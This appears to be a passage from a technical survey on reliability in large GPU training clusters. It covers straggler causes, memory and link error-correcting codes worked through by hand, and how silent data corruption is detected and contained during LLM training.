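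Papers on slow machines often cite the two straggler studies described earlier, which reach nearly opposite conclusions about the cause.

| | Wu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs affected | 16 of 27 (59%) | 42.5% of 3,079 |
| GPUs per job | 512 to 1,024 | at least 128 |
| Cluster | shared by training, inference and other work | used only for training |
| What counts as slow | a drop in speed during the job | at least 10% slower than a simulated run without stragglers |
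| Main cause | network congestion | uneven division of work |
| Cost | affected jobs took 35% longer on average | 10.4% of GPU-hours across all jobs |

Differences between the clusters explain part of the disagreement. In the cluster Wu and colleagues studied, jobs competed for the same network links. In the ByteDance cluster Lin and colleagues studied, the network had spare capacity and the scheduler tried to place each job's GPUs close together. Lin and colleagues cite these differences to explain why they found little trouble with communication.

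The methods also differ in what they can detect. Wu and colleagues looked for temporary slowdowns. Their tool filters out what it treats as normal variation from memory-cleaning pauses and texts of unequal length, yet these are among the main causes of slowdowns that Lin and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues compare each transfer with the median of similar transfers in the same job, so congestion that slowed all of them equally would also raise the median and hardly show up.

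Uneven work can cause large delays even when the hardware works properly. At ByteDance, the last pipeline stage also compares the model's predictions with the correct text. In one test job, this comparison took nine times as long as an ordinary layer. The last stage caused at least half the delay in 39.3% of jobs.

Texts of unequal length cause delays because the work in a model's attention layers grows with the square of a text's length. For texts of lengths s₁, s₂ and so on, it is proportional to

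s₁² + s₂² + …

One text of 32,000 tokens therefore needs 32 times as much of this work as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens, although the total length is the same. Replacing the slowest host would not help in either case.

In a study of slow jobs at ByteDance, faulty machines accounted for more than half of the delay in only 1.7% of the jobs. But those jobs took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for the average slow job. The cluster's health checks had presumably removed many bad machines before they could be counted, so the 1.7% figure may be low partly because the checks work, and it is no reason to stop checking hosts.

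I would not treat 59% or 42.5% as a general rate for large clusters.

The sample has only 27 jobs, so the true share on the shared cluster could plausibly be from about 40% to 75%. The 42.5% figure depends on the 10% threshold.

The right response also depends on the cause of the slowdown. ByteDance's software checks a slow job five times at ten-second intervals and then removes the parallel group with the most outliers. This makes sense when a machine is likely to stay slow. It makes less sense when other jobs are congesting the network, because the congestion often passes and new hosts might use the same crowded links.

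Wu and colleagues' system, GREYHOUND, therefore starts with the quickest remedies. It first does nothing, then gives slow GPUs less work, then rearranges the job so that less traffic crosses congested links, and restarts the job only as a last resort. It moves to the next remedy when the time already lost equals the time that remedy would take. Suppose a job runs at 80% of its normal speed, a restart takes ten minutes and the quicker remedies don't help. The job loses 12 minutes per hour, so GREYHOUND restarts it after 50 minutes, when it has lost ten. The restart brings the total loss to 20 minutes, twice that of an immediate restart. If the congestion clears after half an hour, the job loses only six minutes and avoids the restart.

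In a test on 256 GPUs with slowdowns the researchers introduced deliberately, training ran 1.58 times as fast with GREYHOUND as with no remedy.

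## How are errors in memory and on links corrected?

A host that passes every health check still has small errors in its memory and on its network links. Hardware corrects nearly all of them in nanoseconds, using extra bits stored or sent with the data, and training continues without a pause. The job stops only when an error affects more bits than the extra bits can correct.

### Why bits flip

Hosts and accelerators both use DRAM, which stores each bit as a charge in a capacitor. A neutron from cosmic radiation can disturb the charge without damaging the cell. Engineers call this a soft error because the cell works again once new data overwrite the bad bit. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* describes tests in which researchers aimed a neutron beam at a GPU with HBM2, a type of memory made of stacked DRAM chips. When several bits flipped at once, they tended to be close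 together, which the researchers attribute to the memory's internal structure.

*Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that lasting faults increasingly outnumber soft errors. As manufacturers shrink memory cells, charge leaks more easily, transistors wear out, and repeated access to one row can disturb neighbouring rows. Heat speeds up leakage and wear. Neighbouring cells also share circuits, and a fault in a shared circuit can corrupt up to 16 bits in a single read of DDR5, a common type of server memory.

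The main problem on links is noise. Fast links send two bits at a time as one of four voltage or brightness levels. These four levels are closer together than two would be, so less noise can turn one into another.

### A Hamming code by hand

A Hamming code arranges its check bits so that the failed checks add up to the position of the error. To encode the four bits 1011, put them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and put check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of 1s even in its own set of positions:

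- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Now suppose that bit 6 flips.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Check 1 still covers an even number of 1s. Checks 2 and 4 each cover an odd number, and 2 + 4 = 6, so the decoder flips bit 6 back. This works because each bit belongs to exactly the checks whose numbers add up to its position.

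If bit 3 flips as well, checks 1 and 4 fail. The decoder then flips bit 5, which was correct, and returns 0101 instead of 1011.

An eighth bit prevents this mistake by making the total number of 1s even. One error makes the total odd, while two errors leave it even but cause some of the other checks to fail. In the second case, the decoder can't repair the word and reports an error. The result is a single-error correction, double-error detection (SEC-DED) code.

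Three errors can defeat it. If bits 3, 6 and 7 flip, the total is odd and only check 2 fails, as if bit 2 alone were wrong. The decoder flips bit 2, every check passes, and the program receives 0000 with no warning.

Longer words need fewer check bits per data bit. Seven checks can distinguish 128 cases, enough to cover "no error" and an error in any of 71 positions, so 64 data bits need seven check bits plus one parity bit for the whole word. Traditional server memory therefore stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data. At this length, some triple errors point to a position that doesn't exist, which the decoder can report.

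Modern memory has several layers of error-correcting codes, which can interfere with each other. DDR5 chips correct single-bit errors internally before the host's memory controller checks the data again. Kim and colleagues cite estimates for a chip with such a code and a controller that uses SEC-DED (single-error correction, double-error detection). The chip turned about 45% of double errors into triple errors, and the controller miscorrected about 55% of those. About a quarter of double errors would therefore corrupt data silently, although SEC-DED alone would have detected all of them. DDR5 reduces this risk by requiring that a miscorrection stay within the same small region as the original error, so a stronger code in the controller can treat the whole region as one fault.

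Some servers can keep running after a whole memory chip fails, because they spread each word over several chips and add spare ones. HBM can't do this, since each access takes all its data from a single device.

### From correction to replacement

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use SEC-DED codes for their HBM. A single wrong bit causes no interruption. For an error that the code detects but can't repair, NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors* describes the following sequence:

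1. The driver ends the affected program before the bad data can spread. NVIDIA calls this containment.
2. It marks the surrounding page of memory as unusable, so that no new program receives it. Other programs on the GPU can continue.
3. At the next GPU reset, the hardware replaces the faulty row with a spare one, and the page becomes usable again.

Each bank, a subdivision of the memory, has its own spare rows. According to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, a GPU can permanently replace up to 512 rows with spares. Earlier GPUs could only retire pages, up to 64 of them, which left holes in the memory.

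The GPU sets a failure flag if it needs to replace a ninth row in one bank because of uncorrectable errors, if a row it has already replaced fails again, or if it has used all 512 replacements. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a GPU with this flag qualifies for replacement once a diagnostic test confirms the fault. Blackwell GPUs with a spare memory channel can also switch to it at the third uncorrectable fault in a bank.

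Containment protects the data and usually saves the GPU, but a synchronous training job still has to recover from losing one of its processes. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied Delta, a system at the University of Illinois with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs. The H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days, or one per 88,768 GPU-hours, compared with one per 283,271 for the A100s. Most of the gap comes from the H100s' larger memory, 96 GB compared with 40 GB. Per gigabyte, the H100s' time between errors was only 24% shorter.

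Cui and colleagues suggest that lower signalling voltages and more memory stacks, which make cooling harder, could explain the remaining difference. Heat seems an unlikely explanation on this system, because the published version of the study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), reports average temperatures of 37°C for the H100s and 40°C for the A100s. The memory inside the package may have been hotter, though.

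They also report that the recovery features mitigated 92% of the H100 errors, meaning that the GPU stayed usable, although the job running on it generally failed. The logs contain 19 failed containments and 14 successful ones, which is hard to reconcile with 92% unless many of the 19 were repeats. Recovery times varied widely. The host was back within two minutes after one uncorrectable error but was unavailable for 19 hours after another.

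Row replacement succeeded 16 times and failed eight times, and operators replaced two H100s because of such failures. With only 16 successful replacements across all 608 GPUs, none of them can have come close to the limit of 512, so a few bad banks or repeated faults in the same rows are a more likely cause than a shortage of spare rows. Cui and colleagues, however, conclude that the H100 has too few spare rows, because the limit is still 512 despite the larger memory.

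At Delta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have an uncorrectable memory error every 53 minutes. HBM interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job at a much lower rate, equivalent to one interruption every 3.6 hours on 100,000 GPUs. Delta's figure is based on 24 errors in the system's first months, so Meta's is probably the better guide to a mature cluster.

### Two GPUs on the Korean cluster

Lablup tracked row replacements on two GPUs in its 504-GPU cluster. On one, the count of rows replaced for uncorrectable errors rose in steps, and at each step the driver reported a contained memory error and the GPU halted. The count therefore recorded errors that had already stopped the job. Even so, a GPU that has failed this way more than once is an obvious candidate for removal.

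The other GPU replaced 254 rows in about 55 days, all because of errors that ECC had corrected. The count rose slowly until late October and then passed 200 within a week. The driver reported no error during this period. In mid-November, the host stopped recognising the GPU, and technicians replaced it.

Lablup did not establish why the GPU disappeared. Failing memory could be the cause, but so could a loose connection or a driver fault. NVIDIA advises operators to ignore corrected errors, and its limits count only uncorrectable ones, so the 254 rows would not have qualified this GPU for replacement. Lablup still recommends watching for rapid increases. This takes almost no effort, but one case is too few to tell how often such an increase precedes a failure.

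### Reed–Solomon codes on links

An 800 Gb/s link that gets one bit in a trillion wrong makes 0.8 errors a second. IEEE 802.3 (2022), the group that writes the Ethernet standards, set a stricter objective of at most one wrong bit in 10 trillion after correction, equivalent to losing about one frame (an Ethernet packet) in 16 billion. At that limit, an 800 Gb/s link would have one wrong bit every 12.5 seconds on average.

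The limit on errors is far looser before correction than after it. On links with 100 Gb/s lanes, the optical part is allowed up to 2.4 wrong bits in 10,000, according to Signal Integrity Journal. At 800 Gb/s, that is 192 million wrong bits a second, and forward error correction (FEC) has to correct practically all of them.

Fast Ethernet links use a Reed–Solomon code called RS(544,514). It divides data into symbols of ten bits and adds 30 check symbols to every 514 data symbols. The sender chooses the check symbols so that the whole block satisfies 30 equations. If some symbols change on the way, the equations no longer balance, and the receiver gets 30 numbers that depend only on the errors:

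Sⱼ = e₁x₁ʲ + e₂x₂ʲ + …, for j = 1 to 30.

x₁ is the position of the first bad symbol, and e₁ is the amount by which it is wrong. The arithmetic uses a special number system with 1,024 elements, one for each possible symbol. Each bad symbol adds two unknowns, so 30 equations are enough to find and repair up to 15 bad symbols.

The code repairs a symbol whether one or all ten of its bits are wrong, so it handles bursts of errors well. A burst of up to 141 consecutive bits touches at most 15 symbols. Senders also interleave several blocks, so a long burst damages each block only a little.

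The standard leaves a wide margin. It allows a link, including the electrical connections at both ends, to get up to 2.8 bits in 10,000 wrong, or about 1.5 bad symbols per block. If errors are independent, about one block in 130 billion has more than 15 bad symbols at that rate, which means one every 14 minutes on an 800 Gb/s link. Real errors often cluster, which makes failed blocks more common at the same average error rate, but many links have error rates well below the limit.

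Noise is harder to control on 200 Gb/s lanes. The draft standard that the journal describes, 802.3dj, adds a Hamming code with 120 data bits and eight check bits on longer optical links. This inner code corrects most errors first, and the Reed–Solomon code corrects the rest. Together they can tolerate 48 wrong bits in 10,000 on the optical link, 20 times as many as before. Like the codes inside memory chips, the inner code can add an error by changing a correct bit. Receivers can reduce this risk by recording how clear each signal was and treating the least certain bits as the most likely errors.

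### Checksums and retransmission

A block that FEC can't repair must be sent again. Each Ethernet frame ends with a 32-bit checksum called a cyclic redundancy check (CRC). The sender treats the frame as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. If the result doesn't match, the frame contains an error, but the CRC doesn't locate it, so the receiver discards the whole frame and the network protocol sends the data again.

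A randomly damaged frame passes a 32-bit check about once in 4.3 billion cases. If 100,000 links each had one damaged frame every 14 minutes, about one damaged frame a year would pass the check. The true rate should be lower, because the Reed–Solomon decoder also detects nearly all blocks it can't repair.

NVLink also uses CRCs and resends data from the last good packet, but jobs can still fail. Delta's A100s reported 1,922 NVLink errors in 895 days, and 54% of the jobs that encountered one failed. The H100s reported none, which Cui and colleagues attribute to better hardware and drivers, and possibly to changes in what the system logs.

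Too much noise can also take a link down, even when individual errors can still be corrected. In draft text for 100 Gb/s Ethernet from IEEE 802.3 (2013), the receiver stops processing packets when the number of bad symbols exceeds a threshold, and the two ends may have to renegotiate the connection. The network then has to route around the link, as it does when a link flaps.

### What correction costs

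The storage percentages in the table are ratios of check bits to data bits. The HBM4 figure includes check bits from both the code inside the memory and the one in the controller.

| Layer | Capacity | Delay or slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 that survives the loss of a chip | 33% more storage, 41% more data to transfer | small, on each access |
| HBM4 | about 19% more storage | small, on each access |
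| Optional ECC on a graphics card with GDDR6 memory | 6.5% of memory, up to 12% of bandwidth | 3–10% slower machine learning |
| Reed–Solomon code | 5.8% more bits | about 55 ns per link |
| Additional Hamming code | 6.7% more bits | about 10 ns, or 56 to 140 ns with interleaving |
| Checksum and retransmission | 4 bytes per Ethernet frame | at least one round trip, only after an error |

The graphics-card figures come from *GPUHammer* (2025), a study of attacks that deliberately flip bits. These cards keep their check bits in ordinary memory, so users lose capacity and bandwidth when they turn ECC on. HBM has dedicated space for check bits. Kim and colleagues propose calculating one set of check bits and using it in the chip, on the link and in the controller. In their evaluation, this reduced HBM's storage overhead by a third and made programs 0.7% faster.

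Link codes use power continuously because the decoder must check every block, even those without errors. Signal Integrity Journal gives no wattages, but it reports that using separate codes for each section of a link takes the most power and that adding an inner code to the existing one takes less.

Delay is the more disputed drawback of stronger codes. Johnson (2024), in *IEEE P802.3dj 200G per Lane PAM4 Optical PMD's*, a presentation from the chip maker Broadcom, warns that AI's need for low latency complicates their use inside data centres. The delay has little effect on large exchanges. A path through three switches has four links, so an extra 56 ns on each adds 224 ns. Over the 1,998 steps of a 1,000-member ring all-reduce, this adds up to 0.45 milliseconds, or about 1.4% of the 31 milliseconds the exchange would otherwise take. The effect is greater for small, frequent messages, and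 the draft standard leaves out the inner code on short links.

None of these layers checks arithmetic, because each one only detects whether data has changed since it was stored or sent. If a faulty multiplier outputs 16 for 3 × 5, the memory controller computes valid check bits for 16. Every later read and transfer passes its checks, so the wrong number reaches the other accelerators.

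## What happens when an error goes undetected?

The effect of silent data corruption (SDC) on training depends on how large the error is, how often it recurs and where in the calculation it occurs. Many errors do no measurable harm, but a few have ruined a model, and others have taken engineers days to trace.

### How a chip returns a wrong number

A chip can be defective in one small part and work everywhere else. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, traced one fault at ByteDance to a single execution unit of a GPU. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong answers, while its ordinary arithmetic circuits processed the same inputs correctly. On a GPU with faulty matrix multiplication, they repeated the operation 920,000 times. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.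 They estimate the error rate at two in a billion.

Such defects have several causes. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits stuck at 0 or 1 and others that have become slightly too slow, so the chip sometimes stores a value before the right signal arrives. A slow circuit may fail only at certain voltages or temperatures, or with certain inputs.

GPUs can also become defective with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Clock speeds, temperatures and memory error counts all looked normal. ECC can also fail to report a memory fault, as with a flipped bit in HBM that Lei and colleagues describe.

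The damage depends heavily on which bit is wrong. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Suppose a gradient is 0.001. Flipping the last fraction bit changes it by less than 1%. Flipping the fourth-lowest exponent bit multiplies it by 256, giving 0.256. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, giving about 3.4 × 10³⁵.

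### How the error reaches every replica

Suppose 1,000 data-parallel replicas each compute a gradient of 0.001 for the same weight, but one of them sends 0.256 because of an undetected error. The all-reduce adds up the gradients, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.001255 instead of 0.001. Averaging makes the error much smaller, but every replica now uses a gradient about 26% too large.

If one of 1,000 replicas sends a faulty gradient of 3.4 × 10³⁵, the average across replicas is still 3.4 × 10³². Most training software limits such spikes with gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients when their combined size (the norm) exceeds a threshold. To get the norm, the software squares each gradient, and the square of 3.4 × 10³² is too large for the usual 32-bit format. The norm becomes infinite, and dividing by it turns every gradient into zero, so the step wastes the work of all the replicas.

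In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) observed the effects of silent data corruption on a single GPU and warn that it would spread in distributed training. When the gradients are zero, the optimizer continues in the direction of earlier gradients, which may be out of date. Without gradient clipping, one corrupted gradient made Adam's running average of squared gradients infinite. Adam divides by the square root of this average, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled.

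After a corrupted all-reduce, all replicas have the same wrong weights, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparison can only catch errors that a replica makes after the exchange, such as a wrong optimizer update. Recovery methods that copy weights from a "healthy" replica would copy the damage too.

### What operators have found

Numerical errors and silent data corruption interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times, and engineers traced these interruptions to seven of about 4,000 hosts. Salpekar and colleagues report that each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They all belonged to one expert in one layer, so the engineers could look up which server held them and confirm the fault with diagnostic tools.

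At ByteDance, Lei and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that checks calculations during training. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three caused a visible failure, such as a loss of NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation). Thirteen incidents came in the first half of the period and five in the second, after operators had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

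The next table converts these records into a common rate. The GPU-hours for the two Meta runs follow from their sizes and interruption rates.

| Record | GPU-hours | SDC events | GPU-hours per event | Implied time between events with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 21 million | 6 | 3.5 million | 35 hours |
| Meta, later job | 57 million | 37 | 1.5 million | 15 hours |
| ByteDance, AEGIS | 35 million | 18 | 1.9 million | 19 hours |

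The rates count different things, although they look similar. Meta counted interruptions, and its later category includes NaN errors, while most of the events ByteDance counted caused no interruption. Meta's jobs may therefore have had many more corruptions that nobody noticed.

Google's original 2023 Gemini report estimated that SDC would affect training every week or two. Its later system found corruption more often. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the software repeated about 0.25% of steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and that 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700, or one every 19 hours if a step took ten seconds. However, one faulty chip can corrupt several steps, and the earlier estimate may have missed many small errors.

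Even visible errors are easy to mistake for software bugs. Zheng and colleagues describe a GPU that corrupted an intermediate result while sorting tokens among experts. The program later crashed in correct code because two tables no longer matched in size. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Six had sudden spikes in the loss at different steps, whereas a software bug would normally have caused a failure at the same step each time.

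Stress tests often miss faulty hardware. Lei and colleagues report that vendors' diagnostic suites can take more than eight hours to identify one faulty GPU. They cite a detection rate of about 70% from Wan and colleagues, but in their own test the suite found only two of eight faulty machines. These eight had already passed strict tests before entering the cluster, so they were unusually hard cases. Restarting a machine can also hide a fault. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but its errors returned a month later.

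### Training on faulty machines

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained models on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They ran the same training on healthy machines, using software that gave bit-for-bit identical results on any two healthy machines. Any difference on a faulty machine therefore had to come from a hardware error.

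To measure errors in individual layers, the researchers replaced each wrong result with the correct one before the next calculation. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward pass were wrong. Other machines made errors only in the backward pass, or made none in this test. They then let errors build up within each training step but restored the correct weights after it. The largest gradient error was 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

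When errors were left to accumulate during pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical to those on healthy machines, but the two sets of weights drifted steadily apart. On one machine, the weights showed no difference for 450 steps and then began to drift as quickly as on the others. The weights drifted at similar rates on most machines even though some made far more errors, which suggests that a small error is enough to put training on a different path.

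Errors that change the path of training don't always make the model worse. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions, most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Reordering the training data on a healthy machine changed the answers at least as much as these faults did. But on one task, one faulty machine had a loss spike near the end of training, and its model scored zero, compared with 90.8% for the healthy machine's.

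This is the best controlled evidence from real defects, but each model trained on a single machine. In a large cluster, a faulty machine does only a small part of the work. Taking the measurements also kept the chips less busy, which made some errors rarer.

### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers can test many more faults by deliberately changing numbers during training. Three 2026 studies did this in different ways. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) also used their results to design a protection system.

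| | Altenbernd and colleagues | Tyagi and colleagues | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 60 million to 1.3 billion | 124 and 355 million | 124 million to about 1 billion |
| GPUs per run | 1 | 16 | 6 in the protection tests |
| Injected fault | chosen bits flipped in the inputs of matrix multiplications | error patterns from simulated defects in H100 circuits | four random bits flipped in each selected value |
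| Most harmful | exponent errors in the backward pass | errors in forward results and in gradients passed between layers | errors in attention's queries and keys, and in most gradients |

In the Berlin study, only flipped exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Altenbernd and colleagues then injected a fault about once every 100 steps for 10,000 steps, with each fault lasting one to five steps. The final loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from 3.26 to 3.34. Across the three model sizes, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. A single one-step fault usually had no lasting effect.

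*LLM-PRISM* covers 7,664 complete training runs of two GPT-2 models. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the H100's circuit design and reproduced the resulting error patterns during training. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) within 1% of normal. Faults on up to 1% of steps did not visibly worsen perplexity, while those on at least 5% often did. Early faults did more harm than late ones.

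The damaged runs behaved in four ways. Some had brief loss spikes and recovered, while others had so many spikes that they never recovered. In a third group, the loss settled at a higher level without warning. In the fourth, the loss looked normal while the weights drifted. Some models with nearly normal perplexity still did worse on two language tests, though part of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

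The number format changed how runs failed. With the smaller model, 16.7% of runs crashed in FP16, 26.9% in bfloat16 and 41.9% in the eight-bit format FP8. The share that finished with a changed perplexity fell from 11.0% in FP16 to 6.3% in bfloat16 and 0.5% in FP8. Tyagi and colleagues rank FP8 as the most resilient format, but their ranking covers only the runs that didn't crash, and an operator concerned mainly with crashes would reverse it.

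Xia and colleagues looked for lasting damage. In a model's attention layers, each token has a query, which the model compares with the keys of other tokens to decide how much weight to give each one. Errors in queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but left the largest deviation at the end. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused larger spikes that soon faded. An operator watching for spikes would therefore miss some of the most damaging errors in the forward pass.

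The Berlin study found errors in the backward pass most dangerous, while Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little harm. Averaging explains part of this difference. Averaging across 16 GPUs shrinks an error in one GPU's weight gradient to a sixteenth of its size, but the Berlin study used only one GPU, so there was no averaging. Errors in the gradients passed between layers spread to earlier layers before any averaging, and these were also harmful in *LLM-PRISM*.

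### Do these results apply to large runs?

The mechanisms probably carry over to large models, because exponent bits, gradient clipping and all-reduces work the same way there. Production cases also show the same symptoms. Lei and colleagues saw sharp spikes in loss and gradient size while training on about 10,000 GPUs, and the spikes disappeared after they removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

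The failure percentages are much less likely to carry over. At ByteDance's rate, a 10,000-GPU job with 20-second steps would have one SDC incident in about 35,000 steps, while the Berlin study injected a fault every 100 steps. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a defective GPU may make many errors before anyone finds it, but the experiments were designed as stress tests. Real defects also depend on the inputs. Some GPUs that Zheng and colleagues tested failed only when their inputs were within a certain range, and random bit flips don't reproduce this.

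Averaging over more replicas dilutes a moderate error further, but it can't remove an infinite value, and a larger cluster has more chips that can fail. Larger models may also be less stable. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study of real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlated strongly with the stability of training and that NaN errors occurred with larger models. Small experiments could therefore underestimate the risk of a crash.

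### Watching for signs and repeating a step

The defence that takes the least extra computation is to monitor the loss and the gradient norm, which training software usually computes anyway. Zheng and colleagues found that this detected only 25% of confirmed defective GPUs. In tests where they injected faults, it detected 16–17% of them, on average more than 100 steps late.

Altenbernd and colleagues watch the size of the optimizer's updates instead. If the size changes suddenly, and especially if the gradient norm has also jumped, the software repeats the step before continuing. This added about 1% to the running time and brought the loss back to normal in all three model sizes. However, the researchers switched the fault off during the repeat, so the test doesn't show what happens if the error recurs.

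Repeating a calculation usually exposes an intermittent fault, because the second answer is different. A circuit that always fails in the same way gives the same wrong answer twice, so the calculation also has to run on another chip. Google's software repeats suspicious steps and compares checksums of each device's intermediate results to find the source of the error. It identifies faulty chips within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. But the software doesn't repeat a step if the error doesn't disturb any metric.

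### Deterministic replay

Comparing two runs is useful only if healthy machines give exactly the same result, and normally they don't. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. GPUs often add numbers in the order they become ready, which can vary between runs.

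Meta's engineers wrote a deterministic version of training that runs on a single host, with fixed data, fixed algorithms and no automatic tuning. They run it on many hosts and compare the checkpoints after the same number of steps. Any host with a different checkpoint is suspect. This method doesn't occupy the whole cluster, but the test may not trigger a fault that depends on the original job's data.

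ByteDance's SDCHunter, the system Zheng and colleagues built, therefore replays the original job. Suppose the job has eight data-parallel replicas:

1. The software reloads a checkpoint and divides the replicas into two groups of four. Both groups receive the same four batches, so each replica has a partner doing identical work.
2. It computes a short fingerprint of the data that pass between pipeline stages and compares partners. If two partners differ, a third copy on spare machines shows which one is wrong.
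3. Operators remove the faulty replica's machines, and training resumes within an hour.
4. Engineers replay the step on the removed machines and compare every layer with a healthy group. The first difference leads to the defective GPU, usually within another hour.

The fingerprints slow the replay by less than 4%. Checking after every GPU operation would have slowed it by 684%, and heavy monitoring made the errors less frequent on two GPUs. ByteDance keeps training deterministic all the time, with less than 0.01% overhead per step.

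SDCHunter detected all the confirmed defective GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' comparison, but this figure is partly circular because SDCHunter helped to confirm them. It found 91% of injected faults. Rare errors are the main difficulty because the first stage replays fewer than 100 steps, and a fault that appears on 1% of steps has only a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100. Zheng and colleagues report some error rates as low as one in 100 million replays, but don't explain how so short a replay would catch them.

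An earlier ByteDance method, from Wan and colleagues, treats the machines as a grid and replays the job in two rounds, one grouped by row and one by column. If one row and one column give wrong results, the faulty machine is where they cross. This method also works only if the error appears in both rounds.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication makes up most of a model's arithmetic, and a short calculation can check it. Take

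A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The correct product is

C = AB = [19 22; 43 50].

The rows of C add up to 41 and 93. The same sums can be computed without C. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these two numbers gives

1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of the expected 93. A similar check on the columns gives expected sums of 62 and 72, but the second column adds up to 76. The entry in the second row and second column is therefore 4 too large.

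For two n × n matrices, the row check needs about 2/n as many operations as the multiplication, or 0.05% when n is 4,096. The actual overhead is higher because the GPU also has to move and store data. The check misses errors that cancel out within a row and errors already present in the inputs.

Rounding is a bigger problem. Bfloat16 has only about two or three significant digits, so the two sums often differ slightly even on healthy chips. Ma and colleagues found that such checksums didn't reliably detect silent data corruption on their faulty machines. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that many of those faults were outside the matrix circuits.

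AEGIS, developed by Lei and colleagues, reduces the rounding problem by computing the checksum before the final rounding. GPUs usually add up products in 32-bit precision and round the result to bfloat16 at the end. In injection tests, computing the checksum earlier detected errors about 10,000 times smaller. When a checksum looks wrong, AEGIS saves the relevant row and repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for other pipeline stages. It reports an error only if the repeat confirms it.

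AEGIS also checks computations that training already performs twice. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them in the backward pass. On a healthy GPU the two versions match exactly, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, while checksums and related warnings found the other six. It also covers operations that matrix checksums leave out, which matters because matrix multiplication was the first operation to show an error on only 17% of the GPUs in Zheng and colleagues' study. The comparison would miss a circuit that produces the same wrong result both times, though ordinary stress tests are more likely to find such a fault.

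### Protecting the most sensitive calculations

TrainSDC focuses on the errors that did the most damage in the paper's experiments. It computes all queries and keys twice, compares the size of other results across GPUs, and repeats the step if either check fails.

It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which makes every gradient 32,768 times as large, and divides the gradients by the same number before the update. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about 33, which changes its highest exponent bit from 0 to 1. If that bit then flips, the value shrinks almost to zero, whereas the unscaled gradient would have become enormous. Errors in other exponent bits can still enlarge the scaled value.

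TrainSDC slowed the training of a Llama model with about one billion parameters by 1.65% and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion by 6.76%. When faults corrupted 100,000 values at a time, training broke down without TrainSDC but stayed close to normal with it. Xia and colleagues assumed that faults don't recur when a calculation is repeated, but every incident that AEGIS found came from a lasting defect. The results are therefore little evidence of how well TrainSDC works on a chip that repeats the same error.

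### What the defences catch and cost

| Defence | What it caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor stress tests | 25–30% of defective GPUs in the two 2026 ByteDance studies, about 70% in an earlier one | hours out of service |
| Loss and gradient monitoring | 25% of defective GPUs | almost none |
| Monitoring updates and repeating the step (Berlin) | enough injected faults to restore the normal loss | about 1% |
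| Repeating suspicious steps (Google) | faulty chips within minutes, if they disturb a metric | 0.25% of steps |
| Deterministic replay (SDCHunter) | 91% of injected faults | up to an hour's stop per incident |
| Checksums and duplicate work (AEGIS) | 18 incidents, 15 of them silent | 0.86% when sampling, up to 2.6% with full checks |
| TrainSDC | most of the damage from injected one-off faults | 1.65–6.76% |

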